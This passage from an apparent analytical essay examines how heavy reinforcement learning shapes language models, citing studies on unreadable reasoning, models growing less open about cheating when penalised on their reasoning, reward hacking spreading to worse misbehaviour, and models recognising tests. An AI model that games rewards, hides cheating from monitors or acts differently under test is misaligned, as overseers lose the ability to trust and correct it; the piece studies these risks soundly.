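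R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read, and earlier experiments found that language models trained only on outcomes could drift away from ordinary English. But DeepSeek largely fixed the readability problem in R1. Nobody has shown that much more RL would make a leading model reason in a code that people can't read, or that developers couldn't prevent it.

The evidence suggests that a model's honesty about cheating depends more on how developers use RL than on how much they use. In Google's comparison, the model became much less open about cheating when the penalty could depend on its reasoning, and stayed about as open when the penalty could not. A longer run might have had a different result. Models are also steadily improving at tasks they do without writing down their reasoning, which could weaken monitoring even if developers never penalise the reasoning.

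RL's effect on a model's norms is less clear. In 2025, Byrnes pointed to small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour in models trained heavily with RL. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Reward hacking can therefore damage a model's behaviour even in situations where nobody is rewarding it.

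However, CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and attributed differences in cheating to training and alignment techniques. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. These results suggest that more RL doesn't always make models cheat more, since developers have been expanding RL quickly and the newest models would otherwise probably be among the worst. The evidence is indirect because companies don't disclose how much RL each model received, and newer models may be better at recognising tests.

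Developers could also limit how far RL takes a model from human behaviour, using the kind of penalty that kept the Diplomacy programs close to human play. A strong penalty might preserve more of the human habits that make a model understandable, but it would also preserve bad habits and could hold back the discoveries that developers want from RL.

The claims about systems trained from scratch are almost entirely conjecture. AlphaZero never had to deal with people, so its games are no evidence of how such a system would treat them. Byrnes predicts callous indifference based on an argument about how RL works, and Silver bases his confidence in simulation on tests that Ineffable has yet to publish. The effect of RL on models first trained on human text would be much easier to measure. A developer could train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL on the same tasks, then compare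 how readable their reasoning is, how often they cheat without mentioning it, and how they treat people in situations unlike their training.
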